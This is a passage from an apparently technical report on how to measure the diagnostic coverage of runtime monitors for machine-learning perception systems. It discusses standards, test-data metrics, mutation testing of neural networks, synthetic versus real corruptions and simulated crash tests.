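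His quotations match a June 2022 draft, which he reprints. The published text describes a model and its parameters instead of an algorithm and a model, so part of his criticism no longer fits the wording. But the published version still supports his conclusion about adaptive control. TR 5469 allows learning during operation only at level D, where the AI has no effect on the safety function. A controller that learns in flight could qualify only if a separate safety function fully contained its errors. Those errors would change as the controller learned, so a coverage figure from before the flight might become outdated during it.

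### The standards in preparation

TR 5469 is purely informative, so nobody has to follow it to comply with a standard. Ladkin points out that courts and other organisations may still treat such documents as evidence of good practice. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 will contain guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 will contain examples.

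The series was unfinished at its last recorded stage. The Serbian standards institute lists Part 3 as a committee draft, on which voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026. Diagnostic coverage does not appear in the scope statements for Parts 1 and 2, which cover risk factors, methods, techniques and architectures.

The next edition of IEC 61508 is also still a draft. The current software part, from 2010, has an entry on using AI to correct faults, which Morikawa and Matsubara read as recommending against it. According to TR 5469, that entry and the one on dynamic reconfiguration are under review, in line with the work of the ISO and IEC committee on AI. Until the new editions appear, a developer who wants a coverage figure for a learned component's monitor has to measure it.

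## Measuring detection on labelled test data

The most direct way to measure a monitor is to count how many of a model's known errors it catches. An engineer needs images that the developers did not use in training and in which people have marked every pedestrian. The engineer runs the detector on each image and records whether its boxes match the labels. The engineer then runs the monitor on the same images and counts the errors it detects, the errors it misses and its false alarms.

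Suppose the detector is wrong on 200 of 10,000 images, and the monitor raises an alarm on 160 of those and on 490 of the other 9,800. The monitor has detected 80 per cent of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Machine-learning researchers call the detected share recall. Recall is the closest equivalent to diagnostic coverage, but it counts harmless errors as well as dangerous ones.

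The coverage figure depends on the rule for marking errors. Testers usually calculate intersection over union, which is the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Many tests accept a box if this ratio is at least 0.5. Dario and colleagues require 0.7 for a runway detector, because a landing system needs to locate the runway accurately. A stricter rule counts more boxes as errors, which changes the denominator of the coverage figure.

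Missing labels, like those for the wheelchair users, also distort the count. If a monitor raises an alarm on an image in which both the annotators and the detector overlooked someone, it has caught a dangerous failure, but the engineer will count the alarm as false.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Most monitors calculate a score for each image and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In the example, different thresholds might give these results:

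| Threshold | Errors detected (of 200) | Coverage | False alarms (of 9,800) | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always alarm | 200 | 100% | 9,800 | 100% |
| Low | 190 | 95% | 1,960 | 20% |
| Medium | 160 | 80% | 490 | 5% |
| High | 100 | 50% | 49 | 0.5% |

The first row is the monitor that keeps the brakes on permanently. A monitor that ignored the images and raised alarms at random on 80 per cent of them would also detect about 80 per cent of the errors. Coverage must therefore exceed the false alarm rate to show that a monitor can recognise errors.

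Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots coverage against the false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no car could use. Researchers also commonly report the share of errors detected at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. At 30 images a second, that rate means three false alarms every two seconds, unless the system waits for several alarms in a row before it brakes.

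A good threshold can be hard to find even when a monitor's AUROC is high. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested 24 monitors of image classifiers against nine threats, including blur, deliberately manipulated images and unknown kinds of object. They first chose the threshold with the best F1 score, a common measure that combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are warranted). In 116 of 864 experiments, the monitor rejected every test image at the chosen threshold. This can happen when the classifier gets most of the images used for tuning wrong. If it gets 80 per cent of them wrong, rejecting every image gives a precision of 80 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 score of 0.89 out of 1.

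Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. Balancing the numbers of correct and wrong outputs in the tuning data produced cautious monitors that missed fewer errors. Maximising the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct outputs that the monitor accepts led to fewer false alarms. This mean is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

The monitors did best when the tuning data included examples of the threat being tested. Adding a collection of other threats did not make up for the lack of such examples. Dang and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations may not be representative, because many assumed knowledge of the threat. This assumption seriously weakens a coverage claim, since developers often add a monitor to catch failures they did not anticipate.

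### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Researchers can score a monitor on detecting out-of-distribution inputs or on detecting wrong outputs. Many papers report only the first score, on the assumption that a model works well on inputs that resemble its training data and badly on others.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this assumption by simulating a perfect detector of unusual inputs, which would reject every unusual image and accept every ordinary one. They could simulate it because they knew which images were unusual. They paired each of three sets of ordinary images with nine sets of unusual ones and used two networks, which gave 54 scenarios.

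Even this detector missed many of the networks' errors. The errors it missed were all on ordinary images. Its median recall was below 93 per cent when the unusual images showed new kinds of object, which a classifier cannot classify correctly. It did worse when the unusual images were altered or deliberately manipulated.

The share of errors that a monitor detects in a test depends on how many unusual images the researchers include. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 7 per cent of ordinary images and on every unusual one. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a monitor that flags every unusual image and no ordinary ones catches 10,000 of 10,700 errors, or 93 per cent. In service, if only one image in a hundred is unusual, most errors are on ordinary images, and the same monitor catches 100 of every 793 errors, or 13 per cent.

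It can also be unclear what counts as unusual. One classifier in the study was right on 93.7 per cent of the original images. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the images by factors of two, three and four, its accuracy fell to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent. If images brightened by a factor of two count as unusual, a perfect detector of unusual images rejects about four right answers for every wrong one.

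The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether they were tested on detecting wrong outputs or unusual inputs. One of them, Outside-the-Box, records the range of a network's internal values on training images and flags anything outside it. It had the highest recall for wrong outputs, but not for unusual inputs. An engineer who relied on the usual benchmark, which tests for unusual inputs, could therefore choose a monitor that detects fewer errors.

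Guérin and colleagues improved a simple version of Outside-the-Box by leaving out training images that the network got wrong, so that the monitor did not learn them as examples of safe behaviour. This raised its average recall from 75 to 77 per cent. Recall varied far more between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 18 points across the 54 scenarios.

Papers define "out of model scope" differently. Guérin and colleagues use the term for an input that the model gets wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it for an input that fails to activate the internal features the model relies on. Such an input may well lead to an error but doesn't have to, so engineers who use this second definition still need to count errors separately.

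### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Recall and the false alarm rate describe the monitor's decisions, not what happens to the car afterwards. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, a paper from the same research group, propose three measures that can include the consequences. An engineer first defines one score for how safe the system is after each output and another for how well it performs its task. The measures are averages over the test data:

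- Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the monitor
- Availability cost = task performance without the monitor − task performance with it

In the simplest version, an undetected error scores 0 for safety, a false alarm scores 0 for task performance, and everything else scores 1. The safety gain is then the share of all images on which the monitor catches an error, and the residual hazard is the share on which it misses one. The availability cost is the share with a false alarm. With the medium threshold in the table above, the three values are 0.016, 0.004 and 0.049. An engineer can recover the two familiar rates from them:

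coverage = safety gain / (safety gain + residual hazard)

false alarm rate = availability cost / (1 − safety gain − residual hazard)

Papers on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer, use "coverage" in almost the opposite sense, to mean the share of inputs on which the monitor raises no alarm.

Guerin and colleagues applied their measures to three systems and scored each of them in more than one way:

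| System and scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifier with autoencoder monitor, by wrong labels | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Image classifier with monitor of its internal features, by wrong labels | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
| Pedestrian braking, by detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Pedestrian braking, by accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
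| Drone landing, by unsafe candidate zones | 0.805 | 0.195 | not scored |
| Drone landing, by the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not scored |

The first system classified ordinary and brightened photographs. By the formulas above, the autoencoder monitor detected 57 per cent of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 45 per cent. The monitor of internal features detected 23 per cent of the errors and had the same false alarm rate, 23 per cent, so it was no better at finding errors than raising alarms at random. Guerin and colleagues say they were demonstrating the measures, not trying to build the best monitor. When they scored the monitors on detecting brightened images instead of errors, the autoencoder had a much higher safety gain than the monitor of internal features.

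The second system was a simulated car that brakes when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. Its monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if a box appeared implausibly. Over 53 runs with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare, the monitor detected 76 per cent of the detector's errors, with a false alarm rate of 9 per cent. However, it prevented only about four of the roughly eight accidents that would have happened without it. Even if the runs were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share prevented would be about 22 to 78 per cent. The availability cost rose to 0.8 because any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

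In the third system, a drone that had lost its position needed somewhere to land. A neural network proposed landing zones, and a monitor checked each one at higher resolution and rejected any that contained a road or a building. The monitor caught about 80 per cent of the unsafe candidates. But when Guerin and colleagues scored the zone the drone finally chose, they found that the monitor had removed only about a third of the hazard. If the monitor rejected every zone, the drone switched off its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was, so wrongly rejecting a good zone could also be dangerous, a risk that the 80 per cent figure leaves out.

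### A runway detector with three monitors

Dario and colleagues used the simple version of these measures in their 2026 study of a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or returned a box that did not match it.

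Each of the three monitors had a different target. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended approach path. The second flagged images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) or amount of edges. The third compared the network's internal values for each detected box with the values it had produced for correct detections in training. Without a monitor, 20.2 per cent of the images led to errors. (The paper also gives the network a recall of 78.1 per cent, which would mean that it missed the runway in at least 21.9 per cent of the images, so the two figures do not quite agree.) The last two columns of this table follow from the other three:

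| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approach path | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Unusual images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The safety gains are almost equal, but only the third monitor was clearly better than random alarms. The network was wrong on 22 per cent of the images outside the approach path and on 20 per cent of those inside it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The approach-path monitor can still be useful, because an operator may have good reasons to forbid landings under untested conditions, but its alarms are a poor indicator of whether the network has found the runway.

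Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain nearly matches the sum of the individual gains. The evidence for this is fairly weak. If each monitor caught errors independently of the others, the three together would catch 51 per cent, slightly more than the 48 per cent they did catch. The monitors did not all find the same errors, but neither would monitors that raised alarms at random. Dario and colleagues also consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

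The researchers then degraded the test images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness, at three levels of severity. (Whether such images resemble real bad weather or sensor faults is a separate problem.) The approach-path monitor could not detect these changes, so they tested only the other two. Calculating coverage and false alarm rates from the published results gives a different picture for each kind of image:

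| Test images | Unusual-image monitor: coverage / false alarms | Internal-value monitor: coverage / false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Heavy fog | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Heavy brightening | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Heavy noise | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The unusual-image monitor has by far the highest safety gain on the degraded images. But it rejected nearly all the images in heavy fog and every image in the last two rows, as a monitor that always raised an alarm would. Dario and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because such conditions are rare, and their rarity is a sensible reason to refuse a landing in them. The 100 per cent still measures how well the monitor recognises noise, not how well it recognises errors.

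In heavy noise, the internal-value monitor raised alarms on 46 per cent of the right outputs but only 6 per cent of the wrong ones. This is probably because it examines the values behind each box, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitors for lidar-based object detection, describes a similar problem with confidence scores, since a missed object may leave no candidate detection to score. It also notes that earlier monitors for such detectors judge each lidar scan in isolation. *TRIM* also uses preceding scans, and only a test on sequences of scans can measure whether this helps.

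The ranking of the two runway monitors therefore depends on the test images and on whether the engineer counts false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues find the same problem across the field. Published results are difficult to compare because developers choose datasets and measures to suit their own applications. They call for a common benchmark that covers several kinds of autonomous system. It would help engineers choose between monitors, but Guerin and colleagues warn that the best-scoring monitor may not do as well with a different model or application.

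### Weighting errors by hazard

A test that counts every error equally can hide poor performance on the dangerous ones. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a road-sign classifier, for which reading a speed limit of 30 as 20 has less severe consequences than reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement is also usually less dangerous than missing one in the road. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues suggest in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that a system can ignore a misclassification that does not affect its control decisions.

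In the example at the start of this section, the monitor caught 160 of 200 errors. Suppose only 20 of those errors were dangerous, because they involved a person in the car's path, and the monitor caught 8 of them and 152 of the 180 harmless ones. Its recall is then 80 per cent, but its diagnostic coverage is 40 per cent. With so few dangerous errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for coverage runs from about 22 to 61 per cent, even though the test included 10,000 images.

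Instead of sorting errors into two groups, an engineer can give each one a weight h for the harm it could cause:

weighted coverage = (sum of h over detected errors) / (sum of h over all errors)

With a weight of 1 for the dangerous errors and 0.1 for the others, weighted coverage is 23.2/38, or 61 per cent. A weight of 0 for the others gives 40 per cent again, and equal weights give 80 per cent. Engineers should therefore take the weights from a hazard analysis and fix them before seeing the results; otherwise they could choose weights that make the monitor look good.

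Weighting cannot correct for dangerous outputs that the test has marked as right. Suppose a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall stands 15 metres ahead on a flat road, and the detector's box covers only the top three quarters of her body. The intersection over union is 0.75, which passes even the strict rule for the runway detector. But if the car uses the bottom edge of the box to estimate her distance, and its camera is 1.4 metres above the road, it will place her about 21.5 metres away. At 50 km/h, a car that needs 12 metres to stop would start braking too late. To count this error, the engineer has to compare the estimated distance with the true one, so the test data must include measured distances as well as boxes.

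## Whether artificial failures represent real ones

In the 10,000-image test above, the detector made only 20 dangerous errors, too few to estimate coverage precisely. To estimate it to within five percentage points, the engineer might need 385 dangerous errors, and therefore about 190,000 labelled images. Making the network fail on purpose is much quicker than gathering that many images.

Engineers have three main ways to create artificial failures. They can damage the network by altering its weights, its training data or the program that trains it. They can corrupt its input with noise, blur, simulated fog or a patch that hides part of a pedestrian. Or they can generate entire scenes with a driving simulator or an image-generating model. Each method can produce thousands of failures, but a coverage figure based on them is valid only if the monitor catches the same share of artificial failures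 as of real ones.

### Mutants in ordinary software

Software engineers have used artificial faults for decades to measure how good their tests are. In mutation testing, a tool makes a small change to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests on the altered program, called a mutant. A test "kills" the mutant if it passed on the original program but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

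The method assumes that programmers write nearly correct code, so a small change resembles a typical mistake. It also assumes that tests sensitive enough to detect simple faults will detect complicated ones, which is called the coupling effect.

For ordinary programs, there is fairly good evidence that artificial faults represent real ones. Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) had a problem much like the missing denominator, because nobody usually knows all the faults in a program. They therefore used faults that developers had already found. The experiments covered 357 real faults in five open-source applications with 321,000 lines of code, according to a keynote with the same title (Just,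 2024). Test suites that detected more mutants also detected more real faults, and differences in how much code the suites ran did not explain this. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite later work at Google in which tests written to detect mutants also detected real bugs.

Even so, researchers still described the relation between mutants and real faults as an open and controversial question in 2018. One difficulty is that a larger test suite tends to detect more faults of every kind. Suppose a suite of 100 tests detects 50 per cent of the mutants and 30 per cent of the real faults, and a suite of 1,000 tests detects 90 and 60 per cent. Both rates are higher for the larger suite, so the mutation score correctly shows which suite is better, but it overstates the share of real faults detected by 20 percentage points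 for the smaller suite and 30 for the larger. A correlation is therefore enough for choosing between test suites or between monitors, but diagnostic coverage requires an accurate percentage.

### Mutating a learned component

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted mutation testing to neural networks. Eight of its mutation operators (rules for making a mutant) change the training data or the training program, for example by mislabelling images, deleting them or leaving out a layer of the network, so the developer has to train the network again. Eight others change a trained network, for example by adding noise to its weights, reversing the sign of a neuron's output or swapping two neurons. These changes resemble the bit flips that engineers inject to imitate hardware faults, but they can alter many values at once.

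Ma and colleagues tested three small networks that classify handwritten digits or everyday objects. They created mutants of these networks, usually by altering 1 per cent of the data, weights or neurons, and discarded any mutant that got more than 20 per cent of the test images wrong. In every comparison, test images sampled evenly from all classes exposed more errors in the mutants than images drawn mostly from one class, as a good measure of test quality should show. But Ma and colleagues emphasise that these alterations are not meant to simulate human mistakes directly, so the share of such mutants that a monitor catches can't serve as its coverage of real faults.

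To imitate real mistakes, researchers first had to find out which ones developers make. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) sorts 375 faults into 92 types. The researchers read 1,059 online discussions, bug reports and code changes, of which 149 concerned faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 more. Of the 15 fault categories in a survey of 21 other developers, 13 had each been experienced by at least half of the respondents.

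The taxonomy is a useful checklist, but it was still growing when the work ended. The last round of reading produced 48 relevant faults and 13 new types, and the interviews then added another 27 types. Humbatova and colleagues had stopped reading because no new broad categories appeared, which is reasonable when building a taxonomy but doesn't guarantee a complete list of faults. The counts also don't show how common each type is, because the researchers chose the most viewed discussions and the projects with the most reported issues. That selection would over-represent puzzling faults that thousands of people look up and miss faults that nobody noticed.

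In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) derived 35 mutation operators from this taxonomy and two other collections of faults, and built a tool that applies 24 of them. They left out faults that always crash the program, because any test would detect those. The tool can change the loss function, which measures how wrong the network's answers are during training, or remove images from classes that already have few. Removing images seems closest to the hooded coats missing from the pedestrian detector's training data. But the training label is just "pedestrian", so the tool could create this gap on purpose only if somebody had already thought of labelling the coats.

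### The random variation from retraining

Training the same network twice usually gives two slightly different networks, because training starts from random weights and includes some random steps. A mutant may therefore misclassify an image by chance rather than because of the mutation.

Ma and colleagues tried to remove the randomness. They fixed the random starting values and trained on a single CPU thread, because results still varied on a GPU. DeepCrime instead measures the variation by training the original and the mutant 20 times each. It counts the mutant as killed only if the difference in accuracy is statistically significant and at least half a standard deviation. This is closer to practice, since developers retrain their networks, but it takes far more computing time.

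It can also exclude the faults that matter most for a monitor. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 wears a long hooded coat, and a mutation removes every such person from the training data. Even if the retrained detector misses all of them, its accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. If retraining alone makes accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that drop is 0.4 standard deviations, which is too small for DeepCrime to count the mutant as killed.

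Researchers who substitute mutants for real faults often keep only the mutants with a clear effect. *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* (2023), for example, uses DeepCrime's test to confirm that each injected fault is a real defect. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) starts from 850 DeepCrime mutants and, for networks that predict a number, keeps those whose average loss is 1.5 to 5 times that of the original. Both filters make sense for evaluating tools that find bugs, but a monitor tested on the remaining mutants would encounter few networks that work well on average and fail badly on a small group of people.

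### How closely mutants match real faults

Ahmed and colleagues made the most direct comparison for learned systems. They collected 86 reproducible faults for which a fix was available, and trained the faulty version, the fixed version and many mutants of the fixed version, five times each. For every test input, they recorded how often the faulty network was wrong where the fixed one was right (f), and the same for each mutant (m). They then calculated two measures, with each sum taken over all test inputs:

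coupling = sum of min(m, f) / sum of m

overlap = sum of min(m, f) / sum of max(m, f)

Coupling is the share of the mutant's failures that the real fault also causes. Overlap is the share of all failures, from either source, that both cause. If a mutant always causes failures on 10 images and the real fault always does on 20, with 6 images in common, coupling is 6/10, or 0.6, and overlap is 6/24, or 0.25.

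These figures are close to the best typical results in the study:

| When the operator acts | Highest median coupling | Highest median overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training (DeepCrime) | about 0.60 | about 0.25 |
| After training (DeepMutation++) | about 0.50 | about 0.18 |

DeepMutation++ is a later version of Ma and colleagues' tool. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that mutants made before training are more realistic, and the evidence for this is strong. Their typical coupling was at least as high as that of the other mutants for 56 of the 86 faults, and their typical overlap was at least as high for 64. But they take more computing time to generate. *MuFF* (2025) presents a tool that alters trained networks and generates mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime. *MuFF* also reports that its mutants respond more strongly than DeepCrime's to differences in test quality, though Ahmed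 and colleagues describe MuFF's sensitivity as slightly lower. Either way, sensitivity to test quality is a different property from resemblance to real faults.

The size of the overlap matters more than the ranking for estimating a monitor's coverage. With an overlap of 0.25, three quarters of the failures occur in only one of the two networks. Some of this mismatch is probably due to chance, because five training runs give only a rough estimate of how often a network fails on an input. Still, a monitor could catch most of the mutant's failures and few of the real ones. The match was also worse for faults in the training data, such as mislabelled entries, than for faults in the training program, and the missing coats are a fault in the data.

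Even the "real" faults in such comparisons may be unrealistic. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, checked 305 faults from five published collections. Only 47 (15 per cent) had realistic training data and matched the original report in their faulty code, fix and training data. In one case, a developer had asked about a network that predicts the toxicity of phenols. The people who compiled the collection took the list of correct answers shown in the question, split it into eight columns and trained the network on that instead of the developer's data file.

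This affects the results of Ahmed and colleagues, who took 43 of their 86 faults from two of these collections, DeepFD and DeepLocalize. Only 13 faults in the two collections met all of Jahangirova and colleagues' conditions, so at least 30 of the 86 were not among them. The comparison between the two kinds of mutant may still hold, because both were compared with the same faults. The absolute figures for coupling and overlap are less certain.

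Jahangirova and colleagues also found that DeepCrime's operators could fully reproduce 20 per cent of the faults. The share rises to 43 per cent without two collections that consist almost entirely of faults the tool does not handle. DeepCrime makes one change at a time, whereas the faults in the collections combined 1.8 mistakes on average, and one combined 13.

A more basic objection is that even mutants that perfectly imitated known development faults would mostly represent faults that developers fix before release, while a monitor has to catch the failures that remain. In another of the reports, a typing error in the data-preparation code left a developer's digit classifier only 10 per cent accurate, and correcting it raised accuracy to 95 per cent. The fault was real, but no car maker would release a pedestrian detector that worked so badly. A released detector has passed its tests,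 and its remaining failures may not come from any single mistake that a developer could find and reverse.

Holding back some mutants for testing does not show whether mutants represent real faults. *DeepMetis* (2021) describes a tool that creates additional test inputs, which increased the number of mutants detected by 63 per cent on average. In a further experiment, the new inputs also detected mutants that the tool had not used, which simulated faults nobody has detected yet. This is evidence that the inputs are not tailored to particular mutants. But the unused mutants were made in the same artificial way, so the experiment can't show how well the inputs would expose a kind of fault that no mutation operator imitates.

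### Corrupted images and real weather

An engineer who corrupts the input doesn't have to choose faults, because they can test the same network that will drive the car. The engineer takes an image in which the network detects a pedestrian, adds artificial fog and runs the network again. If the network no longer detects the pedestrian, the foggy image is an artificial failure, and the original label still applies.

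Adding artificial weather to images leaves out the other changes that come with real weather. Real snow brings heavier clothes, wet lenses and pedestrians who walk in the road because the pavement is blocked. A simple fog filter may also fade near and distant objects equally, whereas real fog hides distant objects more. The omission is especially serious for a monitor that uses another sensor. If the engineer adds fog to the camera images but not to the lidar data, the lidar will detect most of the pedestrians that the camera misses, but in real fog both sensors may miss the same person.

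Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, compare adding noise to images with fault injection in ordinary software. They suggest measuring the remaining risk by the inputs that pass the monitor in operation but still make the network fail. Their method also keeps only the new test images that lower the network's measured performance. This is a good way to find defects, but a coverage estimate from those images would reflect the mix of failures produced by this selection. Engineers could correct for this by weighting each kind of failure by its true rate, if the monitor catches artificial and real failures of the same kind equally often.

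Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested part of this assumption. They used networks that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as "road" or "person". All the networks had learned from the same set of ordinary street images. The researchers measured how well each network did on images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at medium severity, and on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance on the artificial images perfectly predicted performance on the real ones:

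| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing networks, though not for every kind of corruption. The results for fog show that the corruption named after a real condition is not always the best substitute for it. Networks' performance in artificial fog explains only about 12 per cent of the variation in their performance in real fog (the square of the correlation, 0.349). Their performance on images overlaid with a semi-transparent picture of frost predicted it much better.

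An earlier study of image classifiers reached a more pessimistic conclusion. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 networks under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Taori and colleagues asked whether a network did better on the changed images than its ordinary accuracy would predict, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores. A generally better network tends to do better on all images, foggy or not, and this alone can make scores on artificial and real fog rise together. Part of the correlation Agnihotri and colleagues found may therefore reflect general quality rather than a specific ability to cope with bad weather.

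Neither study tested a monitor. Even if artificial fog caused as many errors as real fog, a monitor could respond to the two differently. For example, the unusual-image monitor in Dario and colleagues' runway study rejected nearly every image with heavy artificial fog. If real fog changed brightness and edges less but still hid the runway, the monitor's coverage would be lower in real fog.

### Generated scenes and physical vehicles

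Engineers can use a simulator or an image-generating model to create situations that are rare in real life or dangerous to film. For example, they could put a thousand people in long hooded coats in front of a simulated car. But a simulator can only vary what its designers built into it, so somebody still has to think of the coats. An image-generating model may add details that nobody asked for, because it has learned from a large collection of photographs. Circumstances that were rare in those photographs will probably be rare in its output too, though, and engineers have to check that each generated image contains the pedestrian it is supposed to.

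Generated images can also differ from photographs in ways that are easy to overlook. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), a common classifier trained on photographs was right on 80.1 per cent of clean test images and 56.3 per cent of images with added noise, keeping 70 per cent of its accuracy. The same type of classifier trained on generated images fell from 42.9 to 5.1 per cent, keeping only 12 per cent. According to the paper, photographs naturally contain some noise and blur that generated images currently lack, so the second classifier never learned to handle them.

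This difference could seriously distort a test of a monitor. A monitor that looks for departures from the training data might raise an alarm because an image is unnaturally clean. If the detector also misses a pedestrian in that image, the engineer will count the alarm as a success. A simple control is to run the monitor on generated scenes that the detector handles correctly. If the monitor raises an alarm on 95 per cent of the generated failures and 90 per cent of the generated successes, it is mostly recognising generated images.

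A physical test can show whether failures found in a simulator also occur in the real world. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2022) compared a small physical car with a faithful simulated copy. Some test results carried over to the physical car, but important differences remained. Driving a small car on a test track is much simpler than driving a full-sized car among pedestrians, so the gap may well be larger in real traffic.

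A coverage estimate based on artificial failures applies to real ones only if the network fails in the same situations and the monitor responds to those failures in the same way. If only the first condition holds, the engineer will miscount the detections even though the number of failures is right.

### What a correspondence test would need

Engineers could test directly whether artificial failures are a sound basis for a coverage figure. They would need a sample of real failures of the same network, which someone has found without using the monitor. They would run the same monitor, with the same alarm threshold, on the real failures and the artificial ones. Then they would sort both sets by kind, using rules fixed in advance, and compare the detection rates. The results might look like this:

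| Kind of failure | Artificial failures detected | Real failures detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darkness | 360 of 400 (90%) | 87 of 96 (91%) |
| Fog | 285 of 300 (95%) | 58 of 96 (60%) |
| Partly hidden pedestrian | 120 of 300 (40%) | 40 of 96 (42%) |
| Total | 765 of 1,000 (77%) | 185 of 288 (64%) |

The totals differ by 12 points, but they don't show why. The individual rows show that the artificial failures are a good substitute for real failures involving darkness and partly hidden pedestrians, but a bad one for those involving fog. If all three rows had matched, the engineers could have corrected the total for the different mix of failures by weighting the rows.

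Collecting enough real failures takes a lot of driving. With 96 failures of a kind, the engineers can estimate that kind's detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. If the detector has 100 dangerous failures per million kilometres and the three kinds are equally common, collecting 288 failures, 96 of each kind, takes almost three million kilometres. If fog caused only 5 per cent of the failures, collecting 96 failures in fog would take about 19 million kilometres. Even then, the margin of error would be far too wide to support a claim of 99 per cent coverage.

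An engineer with 288 real failures can estimate the monitor's detection rate from those alone. Artificial failures would still be useful if they continued to match real ones after the network was retrained, because the developers could then generate new failures in an afternoon instead of driving another three million kilometres. Whether a match would last through retraining is unknown, but repeating the test on at least two versions of a network would help to find out.

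The test would also reveal real failures that belong to none of the artificial kinds. Suppose the engineers had collected 328 real failures and could not assign 40 of them to any artificial kind. The artificial failures would then provide no information about 12 per cent of the real ones, however well the other kinds matched.

Researchers have carried out parts of such a test. Ahmed and colleagues compared artificial and real faults operator by operator, but they recorded which test inputs the networks failed on and did not use a monitor. Agnihotri and colleagues compared kinds of weather, but measured only the networks' own performance. *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* comes closest in one respect, because it evaluates the same detection tool on mutants and on real faulty networks and reports that the two results correlate. But that tool looks for mistakes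 in how developers built and trained a network, and does not monitor the network in operation. No published study seems to run one runtime monitor on both artificial and real failures of the same network and compare its detection rates for each kind of failure.

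## Estimating coverage by simulated scenarios

A car may still crash after its monitor detects a failure, so engineers also need to know how many crashes the monitor prevents. In a simulator, they can restart the situation that led to a crash, this time with the monitor switched on, and see whether its alarm prevents the crash. They can't repeat a crash on a real road this way.

### Paired runs

In a paired-run test, the car first drives without the monitor. If it crashes, the engineer replays the run with the monitor active and records whether it crashes again:

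coverage = crashes averted / crashes without the monitor

If the car crashes in 200 runs without the monitor, and the monitor prevents 150 of those crashes, coverage is 75 per cent. The other 50 include crashes with no alarm, crashes with a late alarm and crashes that braking could not prevent, so the figure depends on timing and intervention as well as detection. It applies to real crashes only to the extent that the simulated ones resemble them.

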